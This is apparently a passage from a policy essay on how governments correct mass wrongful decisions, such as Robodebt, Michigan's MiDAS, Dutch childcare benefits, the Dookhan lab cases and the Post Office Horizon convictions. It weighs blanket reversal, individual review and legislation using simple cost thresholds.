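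Unlike the refunds and the 2021 payments, the new compensation goes only to people who registered. About 34% had registered by the time of the judgment. Beach drew no conclusion from that rate, but he accepted that many of those who had not registered may struggle with any official process. Any compensation left over goes back to the government.

The company that financed the reopening asked for $71.25 million of the $475 million compensation, and the judge allowed it $35 million. The company has appealed (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*). Any increase would come out of the compensation.

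SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. That figure appears to include about $1 billion in cancelled debts that nobody had paid. The refunds and the two settlements total about $1.4 billion, more than half of which was people's own money being returned.

In September 2026 the Australian Parliament passed a law exempting the new Robodebt compensation payments from certain government rules, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*. The government had promised in *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* that the payments would not count in benefit income tests or be taken to recover other payments, and that an income tax exemption would follow. About 125,000 people stand to benefit, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts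 to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Recipients still have to report changes in their bank balances, which can affect their benefits.

Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives the latest timetable, from 21 October 2026. The agency expects the law firm running the scheme to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, and to begin paying individually assessed claims in mid-2028, when some of the debts will be nearly 13 years old.

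## Individual review, blanket reversal or legislation

Australia refunded in full the Robodebts that were based on averaged income, without working out what each person might have owed. Cancelling every decision in a defined group without examining each case is a *blanket reversal*. A government with thousands of doubtful decisions can also review them one by one, or ask the legislature to pass a law that settles them all.

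### A rule for choosing

Suppose a payroll company's mistake leaves Joan Pell's office with 10,000 doubtful debts. Reviewing each one costs £400, so reviewing them all costs £4 million. Cancelling them all avoids that cost, but people who did owe money gain £1,500 each on average. If 80% of the debts are wrong, the other 2,000 people gain £3 million, so cancelling is cheaper. If only 60% are wrong, 4,000 people gain £6 million, and review is cheaper.

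Let *q* be the share of decisions that are wrong, *W* the average undeserved gain from reversing a right one, and *c* the cost of reviewing a case. Blanket reversal is cheaper when

(1 − q)W < c, or q > 1 − c/W

With these figures, that is when *q* exceeds about 73%. Refunds to people who owed nothing don't appear in the rule because the office has to pay them either way. If *W* is smaller than *c*, the office should cancel all the debts, even if most are correct.

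The rule leaves out the harm that review can do to the people waiting for it. Some fall behind on rent, and some lose again at review because they no longer have their payslips. If *h* is the average amount of this harm per person whose decision was wrong, blanket reversal is better when (1 − q)W < c + qh. Setting *h* at £300 lowers the threshold for *q* from 73% to 61%.

Fairness and public trust are harder to measure. A blanket reversal cancels the valid debts of people inside the group it covers, while people with equally valid debts just outside it still have to pay. People who did nothing wrong may want to be formally cleared, but a blanket reversal treats them the same as people who did something wrong. Still, an agency that has lost the public's trust won't convince many people by reviewing its own decisions and upholding them.

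Four large corrections show how the choice works in practice. Two of them involved no AI at all.

| Case | What was discredited | Main method | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan unemployment benefits | Software's findings of fraud | Review by the agency | None in the modern sense; the software followed fixed rules |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Officials' accusations and repayment demands | Individual assessment | A self-learning model helped choose whom to check |
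| Massachusetts drug convictions | A chemist's test results | Mass dismissal under a court's procedure | None |
| UK Post Office convictions | Losses shown by accounting software | Act of Parliament | None |

### Michigan: two groups with different error rates

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency started using a system called MiDAS to detect fraud. When an employer's records didn't match a claimant's reports, the software sent the claimant a questionnaire and could treat a failure to reply as proof of fraud. Some questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped using. The penalty could be four times the disputed amount, and the agency could take it from wages and tax refunds.

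After claimants sued in 2015, the agency stopped letting the software find fraud by itself. It then reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015, and finished in August 2017. The software had made 40,195 of them alone, and 85% of those were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589, of which 44% were wrong. (An earlier count of 22,427 fully automated findings had put the error rate at 93%.)

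Of all the findings, about 70% were wrong. Suppose that *W* was $1,500 and *c* was $400. The threshold would then be 73%, so the rule would favour reviewing all 62,784 findings, at a cost of about $25 million. But cancelling the fully automated findings and reviewing only the others would have cost about $18 million, and people with fully automated findings would have had their answer at once. An office should therefore look for a feature that separates bad decisions from better ones before it applies the rule. Michigan's penalties could make *W* much larger than $1,500, which would favour review. Even then, the agency could have cancelled the penalties immediately and reviewed only whether people owed any benefit back.

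The review covered only fraud findings, so it left out people the agency had told to repay benefits without accusing them of fraud. Claimants' lawyers argued that refunds were not enough for people whose money the agency had seized, some of whom had gone bankrupt. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that these claimants could seek damages, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement that year.

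### The Netherlands: five years of individual assessment

For more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority demanded that tens of thousands of parents repay childcare benefit, often a whole year's worth over a missing document or a small unpaid contribution. It wrongly treated many of them as fraudsters. The tax authority used the model in the table only to help pick applications for checking. Most of the harm came from officials' actions and a harsh reading of the law. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

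The correction combined a flat payment with individual review. Parents who passed a first check received €30,000. Staff then reviewed each parent's file in an "integral assessment" to see whether the parent was owed more. The scheme covered only parents who applied by the end of 2023, according to Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch official gazette. Staff had assessed all 69,000-plus applications by the end of 2025, according to a government letter published by the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. Parents who qualified had received €40,400 on average.

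For most recognised victims, the second assessment did not change how much they received. The government told the Eerste Kamer (2026), the upper house, that about 60% got only the €30,000 minimum. Given the overall average, the other 40% must have received about €56,000 on average. The government could instead have offered the full assessment only to parents who thought they had lost more than €30,000, though some might have wanted it anyway to learn what had happened to them.

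The first check was much easier to justify, because it could prevent a €30,000 payment to someone the authority had never wronged. If a check costs €1,000, the rule favours paying every applicant without one only when at least 97% of them are real victims.

The government has budgeted €11.3 billion for the whole recovery. Even if every applicant had qualified, payments averaging €40,400 would come to about €2.8 billion. The budget also has to cover further damages, help for the parents' children and administration.

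Work continues after an assessment is finished, because parents can object to it or claim for further losses. According to government answers reproduced by 1848, a site that collects Dutch political documents, 17% of parents object, down from 24%, and the government aims to settle those objections by the end of 2026. In January 2025 a committee advised simplifying claims for further losses to two routes with one generous schedule of standard amounts, and the government accepted, according to another letter on 1848. Yet Stichting Gelijkwaardig Herstel, a foundation that helps parents with such claims, says its method has cost more than planned, partly because the ministry asks for so many documents proving damage. Parents who once lost their benefit over missing paperwork may find these demands hard to accept.

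In *Vragen van het lid Ergin (DENK) aan de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Tweede Kamer, 2025), the MP complained that thousands of victims were still waiting, and that some had serious psychological problems or lived in poverty. The minister replied that all of them had received €30,000 after the first check. Both points are fair, because the flat payment got money to people years before individual assessments could have, but the promise to assess everyone's full loss kept their cases open.

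### Massachusetts: making prosecutors choose

Annie Dookhan tested suspected drugs at a state laboratory in Boston from 2003 until 2012. She later admitted to reporting results for samples she had never tested and to tampering with others. Her work had contributed to more than 20,000 drug cases.

At first, defendants had to challenge their convictions one at a time. In 2014 the state's highest court made this easier by presuming misconduct wherever Dookhan had signed the test certificate. But anyone who had pleaded guilty still had to show a reasonable probability that they wouldn't have done so if they had known about her misconduct. Most defendants were poor, many had already served their sentences, and the state didn't have enough public defenders to represent them all.

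Civil liberties lawyers asked the court to dismiss every case. Prosecutors wanted to keep individual review, since many of the defendants had probably possessed real drugs. The court compromised in January 2017, in *Bridgeman v. District Attorney for the Suffolk District*, by giving prosecutors 90 days to list the cases they would drop. For each case they kept, they had to certify that they could prove it again without Dookhan's results. The defendants in those cases would then get proper notice and access to a lawyer. One judge dissented and would have dismissed every case.

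That April, prosecutors dropped more than 21,000 cases and kept only a few hundred. They thought very few of the convictions were worth the trouble of proving again, though this doesn't mean that almost everyone was innocent. Individual appeals would never have revealed how few convictions prosecutors thought were worth that trouble.

The procedure also improves on the simple rule because nobody has to pay *c* for every case. Pell's office could announce that it will cancel all 10,000 debts in 90 days except those it can support with independent evidence. If 500 looked solid enough to be worth checking, the review would cost £200,000 instead of £4 million. A dishonest office could claim to have evidence for every debt, so someone outside it would need to check a sample of the debts it kept.

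The mass dismissal came nearly five years after the laboratory closed, too late for people who had already served time or been deported. It also left out defendants whose samples other chemists in the same laboratory had tested. The court defined the affected group more broadly in 2018, after a second chemist, Sonja Farak, had used drugs from a laboratory in Amherst and state lawyers had withheld evidence about her drug use. It dismissed Farak's cases and those her colleagues had worked on during her last four years there, because she had tampered with their samples too.

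### Horizon: convictions quashed by statute

The Post Office installed the Horizon accounting system in its branches from 1999. Faults in the software could make money seem to be missing. The Post Office, which brought its own prosecutions, treated these apparent losses as evidence against the people who ran the branches, and courts convicted hundreds of them of theft, fraud or false accounting.

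The first corrections came through the courts. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions referred to it by the Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC), which investigates possible miscarriages of justice. The court held that the Post Office's failures made these prosecutions "an affront to the conscience of the court", according to the CCRC's *39 Convictions Quashed in Post Office Cases*. But each person had to come forward, and many did not want to face the Post Office in court again. The Post Office Inquiry's *The Overturned Conviction Scheme* counts only 111 people who claimed compensation after courts quashed their convictions.

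After a television drama about the scandal caused a public outcry in January 2024, Parliament quashed the rest by statute. The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act took effect on 24 May 2024 in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. It covers convictions that meet conditions set out in an open letter reproduced by Caithness Business' *Post Office Horizon System Offences Act 2024*:

- The Post Office or public prosecutors brought the case.
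- The offence was theft, fraud, false accounting or something similar, in connection with Post Office business between 1996 and 2018.
- The person worked in a branch that used Horizon, or belonged to the family of someone who ran one.
- The Court of Appeal had not already considered the conviction.

Nobody has to show that Horizon evidence affected the verdict. Scotland's similar Act requires only that the business was using Horizon at the time, as the Scottish Government's *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences (Scotland) Act 2024 implementation* explains.

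The Act quashed the convictions in one day, but identifying them took much longer. The Ministry of Justice's *Quashed convictions management information* (2025) reports that the Post Office and the Crown Prosecution Service sent the ministry 944 records of people who might qualify, 40 of which were too incomplete to trace. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Victims and Tackling Violence Against Women* (2026) reports that by October 2025 the ministry had considered 1,002 people, found that the Act had quashed at least one conviction for 611 of them, and written to 574. According to a later letter summarised by Beyond the Vote, a team of eight did the work, and about 30 people it had first ruled out turned out to qualify. The Act sets no deadline, which helped Glenys Eaton, who wasn't on the original lists. The ministry learned of her case only when she contacted it in January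 2025, and took until November to confirm that she qualified.

So staff still have to examine individual files in a blanket reversal. The work is easier because they only have to decide whether a person belongs to the group, not whether the person stole anything.

### What the rule says about Horizon

People whose convictions the Act quashed can take £600,000 in compensation without having their losses assessed, so *W* is very large. The cost of review is uncertain. The government spent £17.6 million in legal costs on running the compensation scheme for the 111 people whose convictions the courts had quashed, according to *Post Office Horizon redress legal costs data as of 30 June 2026* (2026). That is roughly £159,000 each. If reviewing a conviction cost that much, blanket reversal would be cheaper when more than about 74% of the convictions were wrong. At £20,000 a case, the threshold would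 be about 97%.

In January 2024 the Post Office told the government that it would feel bound to oppose appeals in more than 300 cases. If all those people were guilty, about a third of the convictions were sound, and the rule would favour individual review even at the higher cost. But the Post Office had spent years defending false evidence, so its opinion of their guilt deserves little weight. It had also handled evidence so badly that a court might never be able to tell who was guilty. Avoiding further delay was a better reason for the Act than saving money, because two decades had passed and some of the victims were dead and others were old.

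Parliament could still have treated the conviction and the compensation separately. Quashing a guilty person's conviction does the public little harm, but £600,000 is a lot to pay someone who stole from a branch. The scheme does ask applicants to declare that they didn't commit the offence, which is easy to require and should deter some guilty people. By the end of July 2026 it had paid out £319 million, according to *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026).

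### Who the Act left out, and whether Parliament should have acted

Some excluded people have cases much like those the Act covers. Before Horizon, some branches used accounting software called Capture, which also had faults. In the Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Lord Beamish estimates that there are fewer than 30 Capture convictions and argues that Parliament should overturn them as it did the Horizon ones. For now, people with Capture convictions have to go through the courts. *Court of Appeal rejects Post Office bid to delay Capture scandal case* (Robinson, 2026) reports that three cases had reached the Court of Appeal by May 2026, and that the court refused to give the Post Office two more months to respond in one of them. The Post Office is opposing the first appeal, although the convicted woman has died and her elderly husband is waiting for the result.

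The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) also prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters with the Post Office's help. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports criticism of the DWP's delay in reviewing those cases.

The main constitutional objection is that Parliament overrode the courts, when normally only a court decides whether a conviction is unsafe. A future government could cite Horizon as a precedent for quashing its own supporters' convictions. Parliament tried to show respect for the courts by excluding convictions that the Court of Appeal had already considered. As a result, someone who appealed and lost may still have a conviction while a colleague who never appealed does not. Australians who had lost Robodebt appeals faced much the same problem.

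The objection is serious, but it doesn't mean the courts should have continued one case at a time. Parliament could have passed a law setting up a procedure like the Massachusetts one. An independent prosecutor would have had 90 days to identify any convictions that could be proved without Horizon, and the Court of Appeal would have quashed the others together. That would have been almost as quick, would have left the decision with judges, and could have included people who had already lost an appeal.

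### The presumption that computers work

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. Until 2000, a prosecutor who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer was reliable. The change put Horizon defendants at a severe disadvantage, because the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held the evidence of faults.

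The presumption remains in place despite attempts to remove it in 2026. Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to abolish it, but withdrew the amendment on 10 March after the government offered to address the problem through court rules, according to Parallel Parliament. In that debate, Lord Arbuthnot said that France, Germany and India ask for more proof that digital evidence is reliable. Baroness Kidron warned that the presumption makes even less sense now that AI can invent information.

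The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record that it approved draft rules for consultation. The committee was worried about the "potentially severe consequences" of making prosecutors prove in every case that a computer worked. That worry is reasonable, since nearly every prosecution uses phone records, camera footage or a database. But Chakrabarti's amendment would have admitted computer evidence without such proof if nobody challenged it, or if the court thought nobody reasonably could.

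The draft rules were much more modest. The committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* describes them as encouraging compliance with existing conditions for computer evidence and places them in the part of the rules on hearsay. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, which the committee made on 29 June, do not amend that part. A defendant who thinks a computer is wrong therefore still has to find some evidence of the error first, often in a system that only the prosecution's witnesses can inspect.

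### Legislation that keeps the mistake

A legislature can also make unlawful decisions valid. Carney (2026), in *Australian Social Services Scandals*, describes how Australia's benefits agency misapplied the law from 2004 to 2020 when someone's pay period overlapped two benefit fortnights. Under the law, the benefit depended on which days the person earned the money, but most payslips didn't show this, so the agency made assumptions. Some people received slightly too much and others slightly too little.

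The agency couldn't correct the old decisions one by one without daily pay figures, which it had the power to demand from employers but chose not to. The government considered waiving all the resulting debts but decided this would be unfair to other people who owed money. The Commonwealth Ombudsman thought this a weak reason, since the government had caused these overpayments, and Carney agrees. In 2025 Parliament declared the old method valid for past decisions and offered those affected up to $600 each. The whole package cost $286 million.

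A standard payment makes sense for people who received too little, because working out each exact amount would mean asking employers for daily pay records that may be 20 years old. For the debts, though, the rule supports the opposite of Parliament's choice. When the sums are small and each review requires old records from an employer, *W* is probably less than *c*, so waiving every debt is cheapest.

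## When a decision should stay closed

When Australia's Parliament validated old benefit calculations in 2025, it left millions of possible mistakes uncorrected. Every legal system does this on a smaller scale, because appeal deadlines let some wrong decisions stand. Lawyers and economists have long disagreed about how many wrong decisions a fair system should accept.

### The case for finality

Paul Bator, an American law professor, made the best-known case for finality in a 1963 article about prisoners who asked federal courts to re-examine their state convictions. He pointed out that no court, including the last one to hear a case, can be certain it has found the truth. If the mere possibility of a mistake justified another hearing, the hearings would never end. Bator thought it better to ask whether the first court had used a procedure that was likely to get the facts right.

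Late review can even increase the number of wrong decisions. Suppose a benefits office got 90% of its decisions right ten years ago, but reviewers today, with half the papers gone, would get only 80% right. If they decide 1,000 cases again, they correct 80 of the 100 wrong decisions but wrongly change 180 of the 900 right ones, so wrong decisions rise from 100 to 200. Now suppose that an input behind the decisions has proved false, and 40% of them are wrong. The same reviewers would cut the number of wrong decisions from 400 to 200. On these assumptions, review helps only when the old decisions are wrong more often than the reviewers are.

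Bator also worried that judges would take less care if they expected someone else to make the final decision. A caseworker with ninety files to clear might do the same.

In *Is Innocence Irrelevant?* (1970), the federal appeals judge Henry Friendly proposed a compromise: with some exceptions, prisoners would get a late review only if they had a plausible claim of innocence as well as a complaint about the procedure. Otherwise, he argued, judges would spend most of their time on complaints from guilty prisoners and might overlook the few innocent ones. One exception was for cases where the original process had broken down, for example because the defendant had no lawyer. By analogy, Joan Pell would need to show that she might have been entitled to her housing benefit, and her true pay of £870 a month is enough to show that. Complaining that the caseworker never opened her claim form would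 not be enough.

*Reliance* is what people have done or spent because they expected a decision to stand, such as giving up a job after an office grants them a pension. If the office could reopen any decision at any time, those people would never be secure, and it could go back to their files whenever a minister wanted savings. Deadlines also encourage people to produce evidence while employers still have their payroll records. Reopening old cases also takes staff time away from new claimants.

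### The case for reopening

The economist Louis Kaplow argued in 1994 that accuracy is valuable only for what it achieves, and that more of it is worth buying only while the benefit exceeds the cost. In 1995 Steven Shavell explained why appeals can be a cheap way to improve accuracy. People often know whether a decision about them was wrong. If the appeal body can usually tell too, people with good cases will appeal and most others won't. The state then spends money mainly on reviewing decisions that were wrong, instead of on making every first decision more carefully.

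This sorting fails when people don't know what a decision relied on. Pell let her deadline pass because she assumed the office knew something she didn't. Once an input has proved false, the office has the information that Shavell expected the appellant to have, and it can do the sorting with a list of the decisions that depended on that input. Bator's argument is also weaker in a case like Pell's because it assumes a decent first procedure. A procedure in which someone approves a decision without checking the income figure, and the letter then leaves that figure out, is unlikely to get the facts right.

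Finality is also open to the moral objection that a public body shouldn't profit from its own error, as the office would if it kept Pell's £1,940 because she learned of the payroll swap too late. The office can reply that the money belongs to taxpayers, who did nothing wrong. But taxpayers can share the cost of a refund, while without one Pell has to bear the whole loss herself.

### A threshold for reopening

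An office can compare these arguments with a simple rule. It should reopen a decision when

p·L > c + r

where *p* is the chance that the outcome changes, *L* the loss from leaving it wrong, *c* the cost of review and *r* the expected harm to people who relied on the decision.

Suppose an office refused someone £2,000 in benefit, and there is a 30% chance that a review would reverse the refusal. The expected loss from leaving it alone is 0.3 × £2,000 = £600. A review costs £150, and nobody has relied on the refusal, so *r* is zero. The office should reopen the case, and should do so whenever the chance of a different outcome is above 7.5%. (The £2,000 would come from taxpayers, but it counts as a loss because the law has already decided that an entitled person should have it.)

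Now suppose an office is 90% sure that it paid someone £2,000 by mistake, and the person has spent the money on food and rent. The office could realistically recover only £800, so *L* is £800. Review would cost £150, and repayment would cause an expected £700 of harm through missed rent and new debts. The expected recovery is 0.9 × £800 = £720, which is less than the £850 total for review and harm, so the office should let the person keep the past payments. Stopping next year's £2,000 would save an expected £1,800, and with a few months' notice the harm might be only £500, so the office should stop future payments.

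An office with bad records has a high review cost, *c*, so it could use the rule to justify leaving its own mistakes uncorrected. To prevent this, *c* should be what review would cost an office with adequate records.

Some losses can't sensibly be given a price. Someone falsely found to have committed fraud learns that the state considers them dishonest, and a refund doesn't repair that. It is better to leave such findings out of the calculation and reopen them whenever the outcome could realistically have been different.

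Reopening a decision can also do harm that money can't repair. In England, courts approved the adoption of Mark and Nicky Webster's three children after doctors attributed one child's fractures to abuse. Later medical evidence suggested scurvy. Although the Websters had suffered a terrible loss, the Court of Appeal refused in 2009 to undo the adoptions, because the children had by then spent years with their adoptive parents and now knew no other home.

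### Correcting a mistake for someone, or against them

Reopening a decision in a person's favour usually harms nobody who relied on it, but it can when the thing at stake is scarce. If a council wrongly refuses a family a flat and lets it to another family, it can't fairly evict the new tenants, though it can offer the first family the next flat. Reopening a decision against someone nearly always upsets plans they have made.

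*Moskal v. Poland* (2009), a European Court of Human Rights case, concerned a pension granted on the basis of a medical certificate that was later discredited. Maria Moskal, a Polish clerk, applied for an early-retirement pension for parents whose children needed constant care. A specialist certified that her seven-year-old son, who had asthma, needed such care. The social security board granted the pension in August 2001, and two days later she resigned from her job of 30 years, which she had to do to receive the money. Ten months later the board examined the boy's full medical records, decided that they didn't support the certificate, and stopped her pension within a week.

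The court accepted that authorities should generally be free to correct their mistakes, even careless ones. Otherwise some people would keep benefits the state had refused others in the same position. But Moskal had lost her only income almost overnight, and it took her three years to obtain another benefit, worth about half as much. The court held that this was an excessive burden, although Poland hadn't asked for any money back. Three of the seven judges, Bratza, Hirvelä and Bianku, partly dissented but accepted that making her repay the pension would have been disproportionate.

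The European Court of Human Rights case *Čakarević v. Croatia* (2018) concerned the repayment of unemployment benefit. In 1997 the Croatian employment bureau renewed Ilinka Čakarević's benefit of about €59 a month "until further notice". The law allowed only another twelve months, but the decision didn't mention this, and the bureau kept paying for almost three years past that limit. It then demanded about €2,600 back, and a court added interest. Čakarević was ill, had no income and had spent the money on living expenses.

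The government argued that people shouldn't gain from the state's mistakes any more than they should lose from them, and pointed out that it had offered to let her repay in 60 instalments. The court ruled against the government because the state had escaped all the consequences of its own error. It held that people can normally rely on a final decision in their favour if neither they nor anyone acting for them contributed to the mistake. An authority can revoke the decision for the future, but it needs weighty reasons to revoke it for the past. The threshold produced the same division for the £2,000 overpayment.

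The following year, the European Court of Human Rights also found a violation in *Romeva v. North Macedonia* (2019), where the authorities had withdrawn a woman's pension and demanded seven years of payments back. *Overpayments*, guidance from the British anti-poverty charity CPAG, suggests that benefit claimants in Britain may be able to use the Čakarević ruling. That ruling doesn't forbid every recovery of overpayments, though, because the result depended partly on Čakarević's poverty and on a decision that gave her no warning.

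People who obtain a decision by fraud lose this protection, since they caused the mistake and had no honest reason to rely on the result. Carelessness is harder to classify. If an adviser submits a supporting letter that a chatbot invented, someone acting for the claimant has contributed to the error, even if the claimant never saw the letter. The authority would then have a stronger case for recovering the money, but it should still consider what the claimant knew.

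British benefits law often sets stricter deadlines for correcting factual mistakes that harm the claimant than for correcting those that favour them, when it should do the opposite.

### Final decisions in EU law

EU law normally accepts finality too. *Kühne & Heitz*, a 2004 ruling of the EU's Court of Justice, concerned a Dutch poultry exporter. Officials had reclassified its chicken legs and demanded the return of export subsidies, and the company lost its case in a Dutch court in 1991. Three years later, the Court of Justice interpreted the customs category in a way that supported the company. It held in 2004 that an authority must re-examine a final decision if:

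1. national law gives the authority the power to reopen it;
2. the decision became final because a national court of last resort upheld it;
3. a later ruling of the Court of Justice shows that the national court misinterpreted EU law, and the national court had not asked the Court of Justice for guidance; and
4. the person complained to the authority immediately after learning of that later ruling.

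Even then, the authority has to protect third parties and may reach the same result. In *Kempter* (2008), the Court of Justice added that EU law sets no deadline for such requests, but that countries can set reasonable ones.

These conditions cover mistakes of law, so a false pay figure wouldn't meet them. They also favour people who pursued their case to the end, whereas Britain's Horizon Act left out people whose appeals had already failed.

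### Australia's income apportionment

Australia had to apply these arguments to as many as 5.5 million debts. Until December 2020, officials used *income apportionment* when a payslip overlapped two benefit fortnights and didn't show the days worked. They spread the pay evenly over the days the payslip covered. Suppose someone earned $280 on a Saturday, their payslip ran from Monday to Sunday, and a benefit fortnight ended on the Wednesday. Officials would put three sevenths of the pay, $120, into that fortnight and $160 into the next, although all $280 belonged in the next. Each fortnight had its own income test, so moving pay between them could change the total benefit. The practice was unlawful but much less crude than Robodebt's averaging over a year.

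About 3 million people had owed debts that may have involved income apportionment, worth $4.4 billion in total, according to the Department of Social Services' *Resolution Approach to Income Apportionment* (2025). The debts were 19 years old on average, and people had already repaid 97% of them in full. Staff found that apportionment had affected 63% of a sample of 970 debts, and they had enough information to recalculate 409 of the affected debts. The debt fell in 272 cases, rose in 126 and stayed the same in 11, and the median change was less than $100.

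A recalculation took between 7.5 and 30 hours, which would cost roughly $640 to $2,600 at about $85 an hour, the rate the department uses for outside organisations' time. The average debt was $810. When a debt fell, it fell by 20%, or about $160 on an average debt. Because not every debt would fall, the expected gain from checking one was only about $70. The threshold therefore supports the department's refusal to recalculate every debt.

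Some errors were more serious than the average suggests, however. In 29 of the 409 recalculated cases (7%), the person owed nothing or the government owed them money. If apportionment affected 63% of the 5.5 million debts, or about 3.5 million, and 7% of those had the same result, roughly 250,000 debts should never have existed. This estimate is rough because the sample included only debts for payments after 2003, and staff couldn't recalculate a third of the affected ones.

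The department objected to cancelling every debt partly on the grounds that more than 90% of people would still have owed something. That objection is strongest for the larger debts. The 148,000 debts on which the government had paused collection averaged $7,880 and totalled $1.1 billion. Recalculating them all would have cost about $380 million, even at 30 hours each. Under the earlier rule for blanket reversals, it makes sense to cancel small debts and review large ones individually, but the department didn't list that combination among its options.

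It also estimated the cost of uncertainty. If having a debt on hold lowered someone's quality of life by 0.5%, leaving 160,000 cases paused would cost $196 million a year, or $1,225 a case, which is more than the average debt. The 0.5% was only an assumption, but the department had received letters from people who said an unresolved debt was making it harder to get a loan or a job.

The government chose to validate the old method and pay compensation. Under the Parliament of Australia's *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Act 2025*, past decisions are "taken never to have been" invalid merely because officials apportioned income. This applies even if it removes existing rights, although people can still bring claims under the general law in the Federal Court or the High Court. For new calculations covering the old period, officials must first look for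 evidence of the fortnight in which the person earned the income. If there is none, they apportion the income, and if they can't do that, they use the date of payment.

A test case continued after the Act passed. Matthew Chaplin, a casual grocery worker, had a youth allowance debt of $806.16, and his payslips showed his weekly hours but not the days he worked. He argued that officials couldn't count his pay at all if they didn't know when he had earned it. In June 2026, the High Court of Australia unanimously rejected that argument in *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services & Anor* (2026). It held that, under the law before December 2020, officials had to count such pay in the fortnight when he received it.

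The Parliamentary Library's *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Bill 2025* (2025) criticised the government for not clearly justifying a retrospective law. Anglicare Australia, a network of charities, thought the law denied people proper consideration of their cases. The minister replied that recalculation would cause distress and divert billions of dollars from people who needed help now. The department added that recalculation would increase about a third of affected debts, but it could have promised not to collect the increases. It also called the method reasonable because hardly anyone had challenged it for decades. That is weak evidence, since few people could have worked out from a debt notice how officials had divided up their pay.

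The law also did little for people the state had prosecuted. Apportionment had affected the prosecutions of 159 people between 2018 and 2023, and two of them were in custody in November 2023. The Commonwealth Ombudsman objected that the bill didn't address wrongful prosecutions. An average change of $100 can't justify leaving a conviction closed.

Lye (2026), in *Public statement income apportionment following High Court decision*, reports that the compensation scheme pays up to $600 for each eligible debt. Many applicants will probably get more than a recalculation would have given them. But they have to apply within about a year, and the department thinks most affected people don't know that officials used the method on their debts.

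Carney explains that someone who questions a benefit rate more than 13 weeks after being told of it can normally have it corrected only for the future. Parliament could have done more for people with good evidence, without reopening everyone else's debts, by lifting this limit for anyone with day-by-day payslips.

### Time limits, exceptions and expiry dates

A legislature that wants both finality and a remedy for false inputs could use staged time limits like these:

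| Time since the decision | Reopening in the person's favour | Reopening against the person |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 13 months | Any reason | Future payments, with notice; past payments only if the person was at fault |
| 13 months to six years | Evidence that the outcome could have been different | The same |
| More than six years | A discredited input that could have changed the outcome | Future payments, with longer notice; past payments only for fraud |

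The exact time limits matter less than the exception that allows late requests when an input has been discredited. The person should have a year to use it, starting when the office tells them that the input was false. If the office never tells them, the year never begins, so the office can't benefit from keeping quiet. To prevent endless requests, the person should have to identify a particular input and say why it was false, unless the office has already found the error.

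An expiry date can limit the damage from mistakes that nobody finds. A fraud flag or a platform's ban on an image could lapse after two years unless someone checks the evidence again. Benefits need more care, because people who miss a renewal letter may lose money they need. An office should treat the date as a reminder to check, and keep paying until it has done so. If Čakarević's decision had had an end date, the bureau would probably have noticed its mistake after one year instead of almost four.

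When an office decides to leave a case closed, it should add a note to the decision record that identifies the false input, explains why the decision stands and lists any evidence that would lead it to reopen the case. It should send the person a copy and keep the record for as long as they can ask it to reopen the case.
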